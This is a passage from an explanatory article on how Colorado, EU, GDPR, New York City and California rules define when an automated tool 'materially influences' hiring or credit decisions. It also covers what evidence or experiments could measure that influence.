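| Reviewer never saw the output | It did not influence the reviewer directly | Software used it to order or remove cases |
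| Decision contradicted the output | The reviewer did not simply follow it | The reviewer reacted against it |
| A fixed cut-off settled the case | The output was not pivotal | A model supplied the fact that the cut-off used |
| Reviewer examined substantial other information | The reviewer had other grounds for the decision | Without the output, the reviewer would have decided differently |
| Reviewer had enough time, expertise and authority | The reviewer could have disagreed | The reviewer followed the output anyway |

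Only the first row comes close to observing what the reviewer would have done without the tool. Even then, the employer must make sure that reviewers take the first judgement seriously and cannot fill it in afterwards. A time-stamped entry that the software locks before it displays the score would be good evidence.

The Colorado law requires organisations to keep records for three years after a decision. Its examples include version numbers and logs of changes, which an auditor would need to rerun the system as it was at the time of the decision. They do not include the reviewer's first judgement or the order in which the software displayed applicants. The duty applies only to users of covered technology, so a company that believes its tool has no material influence might not keep the records it would need to prove that.

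Human reviews could provide some of the missing evidence. Staney reports that AI "may not assist" when a person reviews a rejection at the applicant's request. If reviewers often reversed decisions that followed the tool's recommendation, the tool's influence would be worth investigating. But the reversal rate would not measure that influence directly, because applicants who request reviews may have stronger cases than those who don't, and the reviewer may know the original result.

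### Tools that only summarise

Colorado's law excludes a tool used "solely" for tasks such as summarising, sorting, translating or drafting material that someone will then review as part of "administrative processing". A second exclusion covers summaries and other presentations for human review, unless the system also produces a score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision.

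The first exclusion applies no matter how much influence the tool is measured to have. The Colorado Department of Law explained in August that outputs from such tools could not "materially influence" a decision in the legal sense, because the term covers only outputs from regulated technology. If an experiment showed that swapping one version of a summary for another changed 6% of hiring decisions, the employer could accept that result and still argue that the tool is exempt.

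The word "solely" limits this argument. The August proposals define an "other inference" as "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion reached by the ADMT". A language model that describes a year spent managing four people as "limited management experience" is arguably making a characterisation, which it would not be if it wrote "managed four people for one year". Sorting applications by order of arrival is organising them, but a tool that puts the best matches first is ranking them.

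A summary that contains only facts and offers no opinion could still keep an applicant from getting an interview if it leaves out their most important qualification. To detect this, an auditor would need the original application and the exact summary the recruiter saw, and would have to test how people decide with each. The phrase "administrative processing" may also make the exclusion narrower than it first appears, since judging a job candidate is more than administration.

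### Europe's tests

Unlike Colorado's law, the European Union's AI Act depends partly on how a system was built. It defines AI as requiring a system to infer how to produce its outputs. Recital 12, an introductory note, excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons" that carry out operations automatically. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition set no minimum share for the learned part of a mixed system. Under the guidelines, for example, a traditional chess program with a hand-written evaluation falls outside the definition. Stockfish would presumably fall within it because it uses a neural network, even though people wrote its search.

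For a system like the hiring example, the company would therefore need an inventory of who or what set each rule and threshold, rather than a measurement of influence. The inventory would not always settle whether the system counts as AI, because the Act also covers some systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded, even if those systems learned nothing from data.

The Act then classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including filtering job applications, but Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, a system must do a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment. However, a system that profiles people for any of these uses is always high-risk, and profiling includes evaluating their likely performance at work. The module in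 the hiring example therefore could not qualify for the exemption, even if ablations showed that it never changed a hiring decision.

The exemption is more relevant to tools that sort documents or find duplicates. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning before selling the tool, when there may be no real decisions to examine. The provider could ask test users to decide the same cases with and without the tool, and keep both sets of decisions along with the instructions for the tool's intended use. This test would not show how the tool affects decisions if a customer later uses it differently.

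The Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, treat combined systems as one system. This avoids the problem that each of the three identical models deciding by majority vote could appear to have no material influence if tested separately.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this restriction to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had supplied a score to a bank, which then refused the applicant a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not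 explain the score and the agency said it had decided nothing.

The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. This is evidence that banks' decisions matched the scores, but banks may also refuse people with low scores because of their debts and income. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores but would have refused 85 of those 95 based on the rest of their files. The score then added ten refusals. A bank could measure this by giving loan officers copies of the same file with different scores, in a test that affects no real applicant. It would need to keep the files, the scores and the officers' decisions. SCHUFA would not normally have most of these records, even though under the ruling the score can count as SCHUFA's own decision.

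### New York City and California

New York City requires employers to get a bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools. The city's rule covers a tool if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors. The module in the hiring example would probably meet the first condition, because nothing else decides who reaches the shortlist.

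Checking the second condition from a scoring formula can mislead, because a stated weight can differ greatly from a score's effect on the results, as the earlier example with a 10% weight showed. The answer also depends on how an employer lists its criteria. If the tool's score has a weight of 40% and an interview has 60%, the score is not the heaviest criterion, but it becomes the heaviest if the employer splits the interview into two parts worth 30% each, even though every applicant's total stays the same. To compare the actual effects, an auditor would need the individual scores and could calculate how much each criterion contributes to the variance in total scores, or remove one criterion at a time and count the changed decisions.

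Few employers have published audits. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 paper *Null Compliance* and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Many of the other employers may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the definition, and outsiders cannot see the weights. New York State's comptroller later examined the city's enforcement and found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance among 32 companies where the city had found one.

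California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which also apply from January 2027, have a higher threshold than Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply when technology substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

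The technology trade association CCIA (2026) cited California when it asked Colorado to narrow its own test. It wanted Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person consults the output.

California's three conditions describe the reviewer's role, so a business can document them with training records, written authority to override the tool and logs of which documents the reviewer opened. This documentation doesn't measure the tool's influence on decisions, because a reviewer could read every file carefully and still accept every recommendation. Test cases with deliberately wrong recommendations would show whether the reviewer's involvement makes any difference, but a business could meet the three conditions without running such tests.

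SB 947, a California bill on automated decisions about workers, uses the word "primarily". If that means more than half of the influence, applying the bill requires measuring a share, which depends on the baseline chosen. By the Shapley calculation, the module in the hiring example has a 59% share when a lottery replaces it and 22% when the older filter does. The company would therefore rely primarily on the module only when the baseline is the lottery. To check either figure, an auditor would need the original applications, a working copy of the system and the older filter.
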